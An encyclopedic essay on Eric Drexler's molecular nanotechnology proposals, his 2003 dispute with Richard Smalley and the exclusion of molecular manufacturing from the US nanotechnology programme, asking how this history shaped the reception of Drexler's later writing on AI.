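# How the nanotechnology controversies affected the reception of Eric Drexler's writing on AI

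## Drexler's work on nanotechnology and on AI

K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer who introduced molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. He proposed machines of molecular size that would build things by controlling where molecules react. A dispute over nanotechnology then damaged his credibility with many scientists. He later made artificial intelligence his main subject at the University of Oxford, and in 2019 he published a long report on how very capable AI systems might develop. People disagree about whether the dispute also affected the reception of his writing on AI.

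### The proposals of 1981, 1986 and 1992

*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, starts with the molecular machines in living cells. The ribosome follows genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins, and some bacteria swim with a rotary motor. Drexler matched such parts with those of ordinary machinery, including bearings, clamps and control systems. He argued that engineers could learn to design new proteins and combine them into machines that hold reactive molecules in chosen positions. Those machines could then build tougher ones that, unlike proteins, would not need water and moderate temperatures.

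Protein design looked like the weak step, because nobody in 1981 could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that engineers face an easier problem than scientists, because they can choose proteins that fold predictably, whereas natural proteins evolved to fold reliably, whether or not a chemist could predict the result. There are about 10^1300 possible sequences for a chain of 1,000 amino acids of 20 kinds. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, some 10^600 usable designs would remain. This arithmetic makes it plausible that good designs exist but doesn't show how to find them. For that, Drexler relied on chemical rules of thumb about which groups stabilise a fold.

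Drexler had some early evidence that proteins could be designed before anyone could predict how natural ones fold. In a 1988 follow-up he pointed to alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch and that was much more stable than natural proteins of similar size. The later step, from soft protein machines to hard ones, has stayed in doubt far longer. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief investigation by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thought it completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, though he could not rule it out.

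*Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to general readers and named its central machine the assembler. Drexler described an assembler as a programmable molecular device that positions reactive molecules against a workpiece and bonds them to it, a few atoms at a time, in "virtually any stable pattern". Since an assembler is itself a pattern of atoms, assemblers could build more assemblers. Drexler expected enormous gains in medicine, computing and spaceflight, and equally large dangers. He predicted that these developments would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or by 2036 at the latest.

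In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler was already discussing AI that would automate scientific inquiry and engineering design, since being able to place atoms is little help to someone who does not know which arrangements are useful. Marvin Minsky, the MIT AI pioneer who later supervised Drexler's doctorate, wrote the foreword. He called the book's thinking "technically sound" and compared the possible effects of AI on human thought with those of language and writing.

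Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), a reworking of his doctoral thesis at MIT. He first analysed the physics that limits small machines, such as how far heat makes a part wobble, how often a molecule lands in the wrong place, and how much energy moving parts waste. He then designed bearings, gears, mechanical computers and whole manufacturing systems, and ended with possible routes to building them. The central process is mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a device brings the reacting molecules together, rather than random motion in a liquid. Drexler estimated that one such device could perform more than a million operations a second, that a system of them could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and that a production system could double its capital stock in the same time.

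Jones (2004), in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, found no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate *Nanosystems* and judged that it reflected the science of its day well, but he saw real difficulties in its proposals. Because Jones was a sceptic, his assessment is fair evidence that the book was a serious work, though much weaker evidence that the machines it proposed would work.

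### From assemblers to nanofactories

Drexler came to favour a quite different machine from the one that made him famous. In 1986 he described swarms of microscopic assemblers, some of them able to copy themselves, that would work together to build large objects. Readers naturally imagined microbes. According to *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a history by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, later analysis showed that free-moving replicators were far from the most efficient way to manufacture anything. They also frightened people. In *Engines of Creation* Drexler had described grey goo, a scenario in which self-replicating machines consume the living world to make copies of themselves, and the history concedes that this picture kept many scientists from taking him seriously.

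A nanofactory is a proposed machine about the size of a microwave oven. Molecular machinery fixed in place would join purified chemicals into tiny components, and larger robotic equipment would combine the components into a finished product. No part of the machine would need to move about freely or reproduce on its own. One nanofactory could still make the parts for another, but it would do so on instruction.

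Drexler calls the goal of such a factory "molecular manufacturing", which means making large products with atomic precision. "Atomic precision" means that every defect-free copy of a product has the same arrangement of atoms. Critics and defenders have often had different machines in mind. Open Philanthropy looked at a dismissive 2004 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The relevant pages seemed to concern the older assembler idea, and Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the criticism also applied to factories.

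### Exploratory engineering

Nobody can yet build either machine, so Drexler argued about them using a method he called exploratory engineering. It uses known physics to argue what future technology could do, without saying when or whether anyone will build it. In a passage quoted in the blog post *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" and takes as his model Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed long before spaceflight that rockets could leave the Earth.

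The method is deliberately pessimistic. The engineer chooses parts whose behaviour accepted physics already describes, takes a low estimate of performance for each, and rejects any design that needs a material stronger than those known. The result is a lower bound, meaning that some possible machine would do at least this well. The 1981 paper gives a simple example. Suppose that a cube of matter 0.1 micrometres on a side, containing about 100 million atoms, can store one bit or perform one logical operation. A cubic centimetre holds 10^15 such cubes, so a computer could have at least that many working elements in that volume. Drexler thought the figure conservative because a good designer would not be confined to identical cubes. An engineer can make this argument without knowing the best design, as long as they are confident that the modest one would work.

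That confidence is hard to get from experiment. A laboratory can test a hypothesis about existing matter by looking for what it predicts. Building a nanofactory, however, requires tools nobody has, so the lack of one after forty years does not show that a claim about it is false. Critics can still look for mistakes. Chris Phoenix, a co-author and ally of Drexler, argued in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* that scientists should check the calculations for specific errors and, if they find none, say that they do not know.

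That is partly right, since refusing to look at the calculations does not refute them. But a system with vast numbers of interacting parts can fail for reasons no one thought to calculate, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal them. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences took a similar position in 2006. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee named no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but held that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments that connect with the theoretical models. Partial tests of that sort are possible, since researchers have demonstrated mechanosynthesis in biological systems and in the laboratory. The two sides disagree about how much such results show about a complete factory.

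*Engines of Creation* also gives a forecast of "ten to fifty years". Exploratory engineering, as Drexler defined it, cannot produce such a forecast, so anyone who holds the forecast against him is not judging the method.

### What happened to the word "nanotechnology"

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the term "nanotechnology" in 1974, but most people met it through Drexler, who in 1986 used it interchangeably with "molecular technology". In November 1987 a British trade journal's report on nanotechnology funding gave a rival definition based on size, which covered making and measuring things with dimensions or tolerances between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US federal programme that has funded nanoscale science since the early 2000s, adopted much the same definition.

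A definition of nanotechnology by size covers much of ordinary chemistry and materials science. Drexler and Pamlin (2013) noted in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* that irregular particles containing tens of millions of atoms can count as nanotechnology under this definition, even though nobody has controlled where the atoms sit. Researchers had good reason to accept the label once it attracted money. Around 1990, a few dozen US National Science Foundation grants a year had the prefix "nano" in their titles; by 2003, nearly 600 did.

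Meanwhile, much of the public still assumed that nanotechnology meant building with atomic precision. Voters therefore expected something different from the research being funded under that name, and the word no longer identified Drexler's goal. By 1992, years before the NNI existed, he was already writing of "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing", so the programme cannot have been his original reason for qualifying the word. "Atomically precise manufacturing", or APM, came later and means roughly the same as molecular manufacturing.

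Drexler and Pamlin also blamed leading advocates of the broad definition for popularising a false and impossible version of Drexler's idea and then attacking it. Because Drexler was a party to that conflict, the charge needs more support than his own word, but the change in definition is clear from the record.

### A timeline of the two careers

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Drexler publishes his paper on molecular engineering. |
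| 1986 | *Engines of Creation* appears; Drexler and Christine Peterson found the Foresight Institute. |
| 1991–1992 | Drexler receives his doctorate from MIT and publishes *Nanosystems*. |
| April 2000 | The computer scientist Bill Joy warns in *Wired* of the abuse of such technologies. |
| 2001 | The NNI begins its work. In September the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argues in *Scientific American* that Drexler's version of nanotechnology is impossible, as Foresight Institute records. |
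| December 2003 | *Chemical & Engineering News* prints an exchange between Drexler and Smalley. |
| 2004 | Phoenix and Drexler publish a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing needs no free-roaming replicators. |
| 2006 | The National Academy of Sciences committee leaves the feasibility of molecular manufacturing open. |
| October 2007 | Foresight and the research organisation Battelle release a technology roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing. |
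| By May 2013 | Drexler is working at the Oxford Martin School, a research school of the University of Oxford. |
| 2019 | Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, publishes Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*. |
| 2024 | FHI closes. |
| 2026 | Drexler is a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and writes the newsletter *AI Prospects*. |

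The 2019 report sets out Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which general AI capability comes from many task-performing systems, with agents as one product among others. Drexler's first publications from Oxford, in 2013, were still about atomically precise manufacturing, and he continued to work on nanotechnology after the report, releasing MSEP.one, a free program for designing molecular structures, in October 2024. However, he has left Foresight, which now says he is no longer associated with it.

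### What "reception" can mean

Whether Drexler's nanotechnology career harmed, helped, or hardly affected the reception of his AI work may depend on what counts as reception.

A work can be well received in the sense that people read it, discuss it and know roughly what it contains, but they may still reject its main claim. Employment and citations leave a public record, but they don't prove agreement either, since a university may hire someone whose conclusions it doubts, and an author may cite a report in order to attack it.

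The National Academy committee discussed Drexler's nanotechnology proposals in four pages and declined to rely on his calculations. Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed him, listened to the audiobook of his *Radical Abundance* (2013), and based much of their account on his perspective, but they remained unsure whether the technology was feasible. Oxford gave him a post while scientists still disagreed about the nanotechnology claim that had made him known.

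A damaged reputation might bring a report more readers but make them harder to convince. Most readers who look Drexler up will learn of his earlier career. The Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned with AI risk write, has an entry titled *Eric Drexler* that calls him "most famous" for atomically precise manufacturing before it turns to AI. In *About the Author*, the biography on his newsletter, Drexler himself presents his AI research as building on his earlier work in molecular systems engineering.

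Reviews and comments on Drexler's AI work come from people who read it and cared enough to respond. Someone who saw his name, remembered the nanotechnology dispute and closed the page will usually have left no record. No one published the same report under an unknown name, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Testimony can show that the history mattered to a particular reader, but it is a poor guide to how many others felt the same way.

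## The 2003 exchange with Richard Smalley

Drexler's most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley supported nanotechnology. He had campaigned for a national research programme and co-founded a company to make carbon nanotubes, and he said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in the field. But he denied that anyone could build an assembler.

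*Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility* (Bishop, 1997), a mailing-list post, quoted Smalley as saying that Drexler's robot assembler would almost certainly work at scales above one nanometre. Smalley's objection concerned the last cubic nanometre, where the reacting atoms meet. This helps to explain why the 2003 exchange went so badly, since much of what Drexler wrote about factories and conveyors applied to scales at which Smalley had seen no problem.

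### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In his September 2001 *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

Smalley started with the speed of production, in a passage that the philosopher Otávio Bueno reprints in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004). Thirty grams of product might contain 6 × 10^23 atoms. If one assembler placed a billion atoms a second, it would need 6 × 10^14 seconds, or about 19 million years, to make that much. Useful production would therefore take vast numbers of assemblers, and Smalley concluded that they would have to copy themselves. An assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself in one second. After a minute of doubling, there would be 2^60 assemblers, or roughly 10^18, which together could produce 50 kilograms a second.

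The doubling is correct, but a billion atoms a second is about a thousand times the rate that Drexler had estimated for one device in *Nanosystems*. The nanofactory design also shows that the devices need not move about freely and copy themselves, even if many are needed. Smalley had some excuse, though, because Drexler himself had described self-copying assemblers in 1986.

Smalley argued against the assembler on the grounds that a chemical bond is sensitive to every atom nearby, so a device that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours. He said that an ordinary reaction involves between five and fifteen atoms in a space no more than a nanometre across. The fat fingers problem is that if each atom needs its own manipulator, there is not enough room, because the manipulators' fingers are also made of atoms. The sticky fingers problem is that an atom will bond to the finger that carries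 it and may not come off in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental.

When Finney (2001) posted long extracts to a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, he remarked that none of this was new to people who followed the subject. An interviewee in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* had used both phrases in 1997. Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal before the end of 2001. In April 2003, Drexler sent Smalley an open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists, and accused him of attacking a straw man. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed to pick up atoms one at a time. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, which does not require the kind of fingers Smalley described. According to Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* (2003), Drexler wrote again about two months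 later because Smalley had not replied directly.

The distinction between atoms and molecules matters because bonds already hold a molecule's atoms together, so a tool that grips one end of the molecule carries the rest along. Smalley was counting atoms, but a designer needs to count the things that must be steered separately. Freitas and Merkle (2004) pointed out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that there are often only two of these. One reactant can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. The experimenters Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle-like tip can image and move single atoms and molecules.

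Freitas and Merkle were hardly neutral, since they designed tools for mechanosynthesis, but any biologist can check their best counterexample, the ribosome. It builds exact proteins without gripping individual atoms, and then releases them. Ribosomes could not work if "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" were fundamental barriers to building molecules by position, though they do not show that a machine could build diamond in a vacuum.

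A tool can release an atom if its bonds to the atom break before the atom's bonds to the surface do. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes a reaction that Ralph Merkle and a colleague worked out with standard quantum chemistry. A tool carries a carbon atom to a diamond surface, where the atom bonds to a pair of surface atoms. The tool then twists 90 degrees, breaking one of its two bonds to the carbon, and pulls away, breaking the other and leaving the carbon on the surface. Nobody had yet carried out the reaction, but the calculation is a specific answer to Smalley's claim that stickiness is unavoidable.

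### Enzymes and water

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, made the dispute its cover story on 1 December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters: Drexler's letter from April, Smalley's response, Drexler's counter, and Smalley's conclusion.

Smalley's response was friendly. He apologised for any offence, thanked Drexler for his book, and counted it as progress that both rejected the fingers. He then argued that the objection also held for molecules, which have more atoms to control and would need even more fingers. Drexler had the better argument on this point, replying that atoms are sticky and so stay attached to their neighbours.

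Smalley's main challenge, however, came from a phrase in the open letter. Drexler had written that "like enzymes and ribosomes, proposed assemblers neither have nor need" such fingers. He meant that assemblers, like enzymes, would have no fingers. Smalley took him to mean that an assembler would use something like enzymes as its tools, and Bueno reads the sentence the same way, as an admission. The mistake was easy to make because Drexler's 1981 paper had started from the ribosome and proposed proteins as the first machines.

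Bueno calls Smalley's next argument "Smalley's dilemma". If the assembler uses enzymes, it needs water, so it cannot make anything unstable in water. Smalley pointed out that living things make no silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, so a water-based assembler could never build a radio or a laser. If the assembler works without water, it depends on a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

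Smalley's claim that enzymes need water to work was out of date. In its reply, Foresight Institute cited a 1984 paper in *Science* by Zaks and Klibanov, who found that many enzymes that ordinarily work in water also work in dry organic solvents. Some can act on vapours, with no liquid present. But the correction helps Drexler less than Foresight supposed, because its examples are all still enzymes and none of them makes silicon or steel.

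Drexler himself did not use this reply. He wrote that nanofactories contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots. In his description, computers would control the factories and conveyors would carry the parts. Bueno concludes that Drexler addressed neither side of the dilemma and retreated from chemistry to mechanics.

Drexler did address the chemistry, but only briefly and in general terms. By ruling out enzymes he accepted that it would be dry. He argued that chemical groups fixed beside the reacting ones would reproduce the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. A device could hold two molecules in the best alignment while their vibrations brought them into contact more than 10^12 times a second, and it would prevent most side reactions by keeping other molecules away. But he placed this account among passages about factories, Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture and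 the danger of falling behind other countries. Smalley, a chemist, had asked for the chemistry, and Drexler referred him to *Nanosystems* for the analysis.

### Which reactions would work

In his last letter, Smalley restated the problem of control in terms that did not depend on fingers. He wrote that a reaction follows a path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace", whose dimensions are the coordinates of the atoms. Each atom has three coordinates, so it takes 45 numbers to describe the positions of fifteen atoms. A robot arm can set only about six numbers, three for the position of what it holds and three for its orientation. Smalley therefore argued that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one.

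Richard Jones, the sceptical physicist who had found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*, argued in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (Jones, 2004) that if Smalley's reasoning were sound, conventional chemistry would be impossible too. Jones explained that energy guides the atoms in an ordinary flask, where there is no arm. Every possible arrangement of the atoms can be pictured as a point in a landscape, with its energy as the height. The starting molecules lie in one deep valley and the products in another, with a pass between them. The atoms nearly always cross by the pass, because the mountains on either side are too high. Fixing one molecule to a surface and holding the other in place takes away some of their freedom, which ought to make the route simpler.

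Jones also cited an experiment in which Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to make a molecule of biphenyl from two molecules of iodobenzene, bringing the pieces together mechanically and then joining them. He added that they had worked at 20 kelvin, presumably to keep the molecules in place, and that they had to inject and withdraw electrons through the tip as well as push. One reaction under those conditions is far from a factory, but Jones suspected that people would have called this kind of reaction impossible on Smalley's argument.

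Smalley made a better objection in one sentence. Drexler had written that if an arrangement yields the wrong product, the designer must change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of conditions and targets would work reliably.

Jones's landscape explains why a push can lead to a predictable product when someone has chosen a sensible start and target, but not how many such pairs there are. A few would not be enough, because the reactions have to make every part of a useful machine, including the tools that perform them. They also have to be extremely reliable. At one mistake in every million placements, a part that took a billion placements would contain about a thousand mistakes. Drexler held that well-chosen reactions would be as dependable as the switches in a computer and that redundancy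 would take care of failures, but he did not list the reactions. The magazine printed a diagram of one, a carbon-depositing step of the kind that Merkle had calculated.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, challenged advocates about the same gap in a public debate in 2005. He said that nobody had yet taken the most basic step, pulling a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. He then won funding to do such experiments himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* later reported that the work was going badly with diamond and rather better with silicon.

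Moriarty criticized both sides of the exchange. He thought Smalley had misunderstood mechanosynthesis and raised flawed objections to its physical chemistry. He also thought Drexler had chosen the materials in *Nanosystems* cleverly, but could not see why anyone then claimed that the scheme would extend to practically every other material. In his letter to Smalley, Drexler had spoken of metals, semiconductors, diamond and all the products of organic synthesis, and this breadth was the least supported part of his case.

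Smalley overreached here as well. He wrote that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work, which does not follow. Freitas and Merkle observe that one feasible design would prove an assembler possible, whereas proving it impossible requires ruling out every design anyone could think of. Smalley therefore had grounds to doubt a machine for which no one could list the reactions, but not to say "never".

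### Fear and public support

Baum reported that Smalley also believed speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it, a complaint that did not depend on chemistry. Bill Joy had published his warning in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of tiny machines hunts people, had appeared in 2002. Smalley had already called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" in a federal report on the social implications of the field. The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* preserves the remark.

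Smalley ended the exchange with a story about a school visit. Some 700 pupils near Houston had come to hear him speak, and hundreds of them had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks". Smalley read the top thirty. Almost half assumed that nanobots could copy themselves, and most feared for their future once the machines got loose. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty prize essays from one school district are poor evidence of what the public believed, and they do not show whether the pupils got the idea from Drexler or from Crichton.

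Salon described a business camp that feared talk of nanobots would scare off investors and strengthen calls for a moratorium, which the Canadian environmental organisation ETC Group had already made. It cited a figure from the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group in New York, that more than 1,000 new companies had started work on some aspect of nanotechnology within a few years. Smalley's own company was among those hoping to sell nanotubes. Drexler also wanted something, an independent review of molecular manufacturing and an engineering programme to pursue it. Howard Lovy, news editor of the trade magazine *Small Times*, told Salon that the two men were really fighting over how the public and the government would see nanotechnology, not over molecular manufacturing.

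Drexler answered the charge of scaremongering by arguing that the possibility of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent. He warned that trying to calm people with false claims of impossibility would fail and would expose researchers to a "destructive backlash". The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, also predicted that Smalley's denials would backfire. Both predictions depend on Smalley being wrong about the chemistry. If nobody can build a self-replicating nanobot, it is accurate to tell children so. A writer in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued against Smalley that until someone shows Drexler's version of nanotechnology to be unsound, its power to frighten children is no reason to dismiss it.

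By this stage the two men were discussing different machines. The "monster" Smalley described in his last letter was the self-copying assembler of *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler was defending a nanofactory with no free-roaming replicators. But Drexler did not withdraw the grey goo warning until 2004, and the schoolchildren could hardly have known that he had changed the design.

### Who was right and who lost standing

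Smalley's objections about fingers and hyperspace fail, but his doubt about the range of reliable reactions stands. Few informed readers at the time or since have called the exchange decisive. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed for its 2015 investigation suggested that it had settled whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible. In January 2004 the magazine ran four pages of readers' letters, *Drexler and Smalley: Views from the gallery* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004). The eight correspondents included Drexler's co-author Chris Phoenix, so the letters show interest in the exchange but don't measure opinion among chemists. A friend of Jones's who taught nanotechnology to second-year students at the University of Pennsylvania asked a class who had won, and an overwhelming majority chose Drexler.

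Students' opinions did not decide Drexler's scientific reputation. James von Ehr, who founded the nanotechnology company Zyvex, said that Drexler had not helped himself by getting into a fight with a Nobel laureate. The Royal Society's dismissive report of 2004 is firmer evidence of the exchange's effect, because within a year it used the inconclusive letters in its short case against molecular manufacturing. Open Philanthropy found that the report's passages on the subject cited only the Drexler–Smalley correspondence, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. The Society might have reached the same view without the letters, since Whitesides was a critic in his own right.

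Bueno, a philosopher, offers a reason why Drexler could lose ground with chemists without losing the argument. Engineers like Drexler try to show that a device breaks no known physical law, while chemists like Smalley want effects that someone can produce and detect in a laboratory. Each man met his own standard and failed the other's, and Bueno argues that they had no shared standard for judging the dispute without begging the question. He expects most chemists to accept Smalley's criticism because they share Smalley's methods and values. He did no survey, but his expectation fits what the Royal Society did.

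Bueno then tries to decide between the two positions, but his argument here is less convincing. He finds Smalley's demand for detectable results the more adequate approach because both men agreed that building an assembler would take suitable instruments, though he grants that this does not vindicate Smalley's criticism of Drexler. But needing instruments to build an assembler does not mean that one needs results from them to argue that it is possible. Bueno also attributes to Drexler a demand for perfect control over molecules, although *Nanosystems* includes estimates of how often a molecule will end up in the wrong place.

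In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin (2011) looked instead at how the dispute came to look like a contest between two men. They describe both men as doing "boundary work", which means trying to settle what counts as part of a science and who may speak for it. Smalley clearly does this in his last letter when he calls on "others in the chemical community" to join him, which places Drexler outside that community. They give as much weight to what they call para-scientific media, publications closely tied to scientific journals that also seek other expert readers. They argue that people at these publications recruited Drexler and Smalley to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed views, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas. A cover story "for and against" assemblers had no obvious place for someone like Jones or Moriarty,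 who rejected Smalley's reasoning but still doubted Drexler's machine.

The case study is good evidence of how the choice came to seem so stark, but it covers only one feature and cannot measure how many scientists thought less of Drexler afterwards. It also cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of everything else that had counted against him. The *Scientific American* writer Gary Stix had published a highly critical article on Drexler's programme in 1996, five years before Smalley's article, and grey goo had been putting scientists off for even longer.

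The damage was also uneven. Kurzweil sided with Drexler immediately. Many years later, *grey goo is unlikely*, a post on a forum where people also discuss AI risk, said Smalley had made up an unworkable approach and then argued against it. Someone who remembers the exchange that way has little reason to think less of Drexler because of it.

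## How molecular manufacturing was left out of the US nanotechnology programme

Drexler and Smalley's letters appeared on 1 December 2003. Two days later President George W. Bush signed a law promising long-term support for federal nanotechnology research. Foresight treated the two events as parts of one dispute, saying in *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge* that Smalley had failed to defend national policy. Few laypeople could judge an argument about reactive molecules, but they could see that the government was spending close to a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology and hardly any of it on the kind Drexler had proposed.

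### What the NNI paid for

Since its launch in 2000, the National Nanotechnology Initiative has coordinated federal agencies, such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, which pay for research from their own budgets. The initiative itself gives no grants. The House Committee on Science (2003), in its report on the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, gave the combined budget request as $464 million for 2001 and $849 million for 2004. Because there was no central fund from which one official could have removed molecular manufacturing, its absence came from many separate decisions about what to support.

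Adam Marblestone, a scientist at MIT who advised Open Philanthropy, gave his impression of those decisions in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014). He thought that the early advocates of molecular manufacturing had inspired the NNI, but that the programme, faced with alarm about "nano-bots" and grey goo, then turned to small, easily achievable projects such as new types of nanoparticle. He added that he was not an expert on the history.

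Politicians continued to talk about Drexler's grander version of nanotechnology. In November 2003 Representative Michael Burgess told the House that technology was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis quoted him in 2004 and argued that lawmakers thought they were investing in Drexler's vision. *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* (2005), by the journal's editors, said that Congress clearly wanted some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing. The speeches are good evidence of where the excitement came from but weaker evidence of what Congress wanted to fund, since neither the House bill nor the final law set aside research money for molecular manufacturing. The House had asked only for a study of whether it was possible.

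### How the feasibility study changed

On 9 April 2003 the House science committee heard testimony from Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, and from Ray Kurzweil. Three weeks later the committee accepted Representative David Wu's amendment by voice vote, adding the study to the bill under the heading "Study on molecular manufacturing" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2003). The reviewers were to identify the main scientific and technical barriers and seek a consensus on whether the technology was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might reach commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to a summary by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

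Howard Lovy, the trade-magazine editor, noticed in *Why won't we take that one small step?* (2003) that by November the Senate's version no longer included the study. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) instead ordered "a one-time study" of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". In this process, molecules jostle at random until they settle into an ordered structure, as water molecules do when they form ice. Drexler's proposal depends on a device that replaces the random jostling. Self-assembly was also already known to be feasible, because manufacturers were using it to make membranes and simple sensors.

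Tim Harper and Paul Holister, analysts at the consultancy Cientifica, thought the new wording was a mistake by someone who did not understand the subject. Lovy disagreed in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), calling the change obviously political.

Later testimony supports Lovy. The NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had disliked Drexler's influence from the start. At its launch, according to Semiconductor Digest's *New NanoBusiness Alliance*, an organiser complained that people saw only the "science fiction aspect" of nanotechnology and did not realise it was already in sunscreen. Nathan Tinker, the Alliance's executive vice president, later told a journalist that in the autumn of 2003 its leaders had gone to Senator John McCain's staff and described the House's provisions on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines as troublesome. They wanted the government to favour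 technologies with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so". Rawstern (2003) collected Tinker's statement with others from the quarrel in *Molecular Nanotechnology*. The Congressional Record lists McCain among five senators behind an amendment to the Senate bill.

Tinker's superior, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the critics for imagining a "devious cabal". Yet he had told a reporter, in remarks quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He doubted that the study would touch on molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing the study".

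Tinker's account is strong evidence that the lobbying took place, because he spoke for the organisation that had most reason to deny it. It doesn't show whether McCain's staff changed the text because of the lobbying or because they had doubts of their own. The Alliance got only part of what it wanted. Congress kept a separate study on responsible development, whose topics still included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. Legislators were therefore willing to ask about the dangers of such machines, but they had dropped the question of whether anyone could build a molecular factory.

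The fear of a public backlash was real. In February 2005, a reporter asked Senator George Allen, one of the law's sponsors, about the ethics of nanotechnology. Allen replied that the biggest challenge was public perception of problems such as grey goo, and warned of a reaction like the European one against genetically modified food (Keiper 2005, *Nano Does D.C.*).

### The 2006 review

The study went to the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The study's instructions mentioned only self-assembly, but the committee decided to look at molecular manufacturing as well, so the official review included the subject despite the lobbying.

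The committee held a workshop in February 2005 at which Drexler presented his case. Keiper's *Molecules, machines and miracles* (2005) reports that Don Eigler of IBM, who had helped to spell out the company's name in single atoms, called molecular manufacturing "speculation," "supposition" and "fantasy". Foresight Institute's *NAS review of molecular manufacturing* records that David Berube, a University of South Carolina professor and longtime competitive debate coach, thought the proponents had presented "a very strong case" for including the subject in the NNI. Clayton Teague, who headed the NNI's coordination office, told Drexler "I agree with you very much", in an exchange that Foresight reprinted in *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*. Teague's polite remark at a public meeting committed him to very little, but it suggests that not all the programme's leaders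 were openly hostile.

The National Research Council committee's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), introduces molecular manufacturing through a weakness in self-assembly. Simple self-assembly has no mechanism for correcting errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If one join in 10,000 goes wrong, an object with 100 joins will come out perfect about 99 times in 100, but one with 100,000 joins will come out perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts. Building complicated things from molecules therefore requires some form of guidance or correction. The committee concluded that its important task was to assess these more sophisticated processes, although Congress had not asked about them.

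The committee found some encouraging experiments. Researchers had used the tip of a scanning probe to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and a team in Australia had used the method to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon. The committee saw "no fundamental physical barrier" to patterning matter at the scale of atoms. Chipmakers' smallest features were then 90 nanometres, and if these kept halving every five years or so, industry would reach that scale in about 40 years. The committee also warned of "a vast gulf" between these slow, difficult experiments and mass production, and patterning a surface falls far short of assembling a three-dimensional machine.

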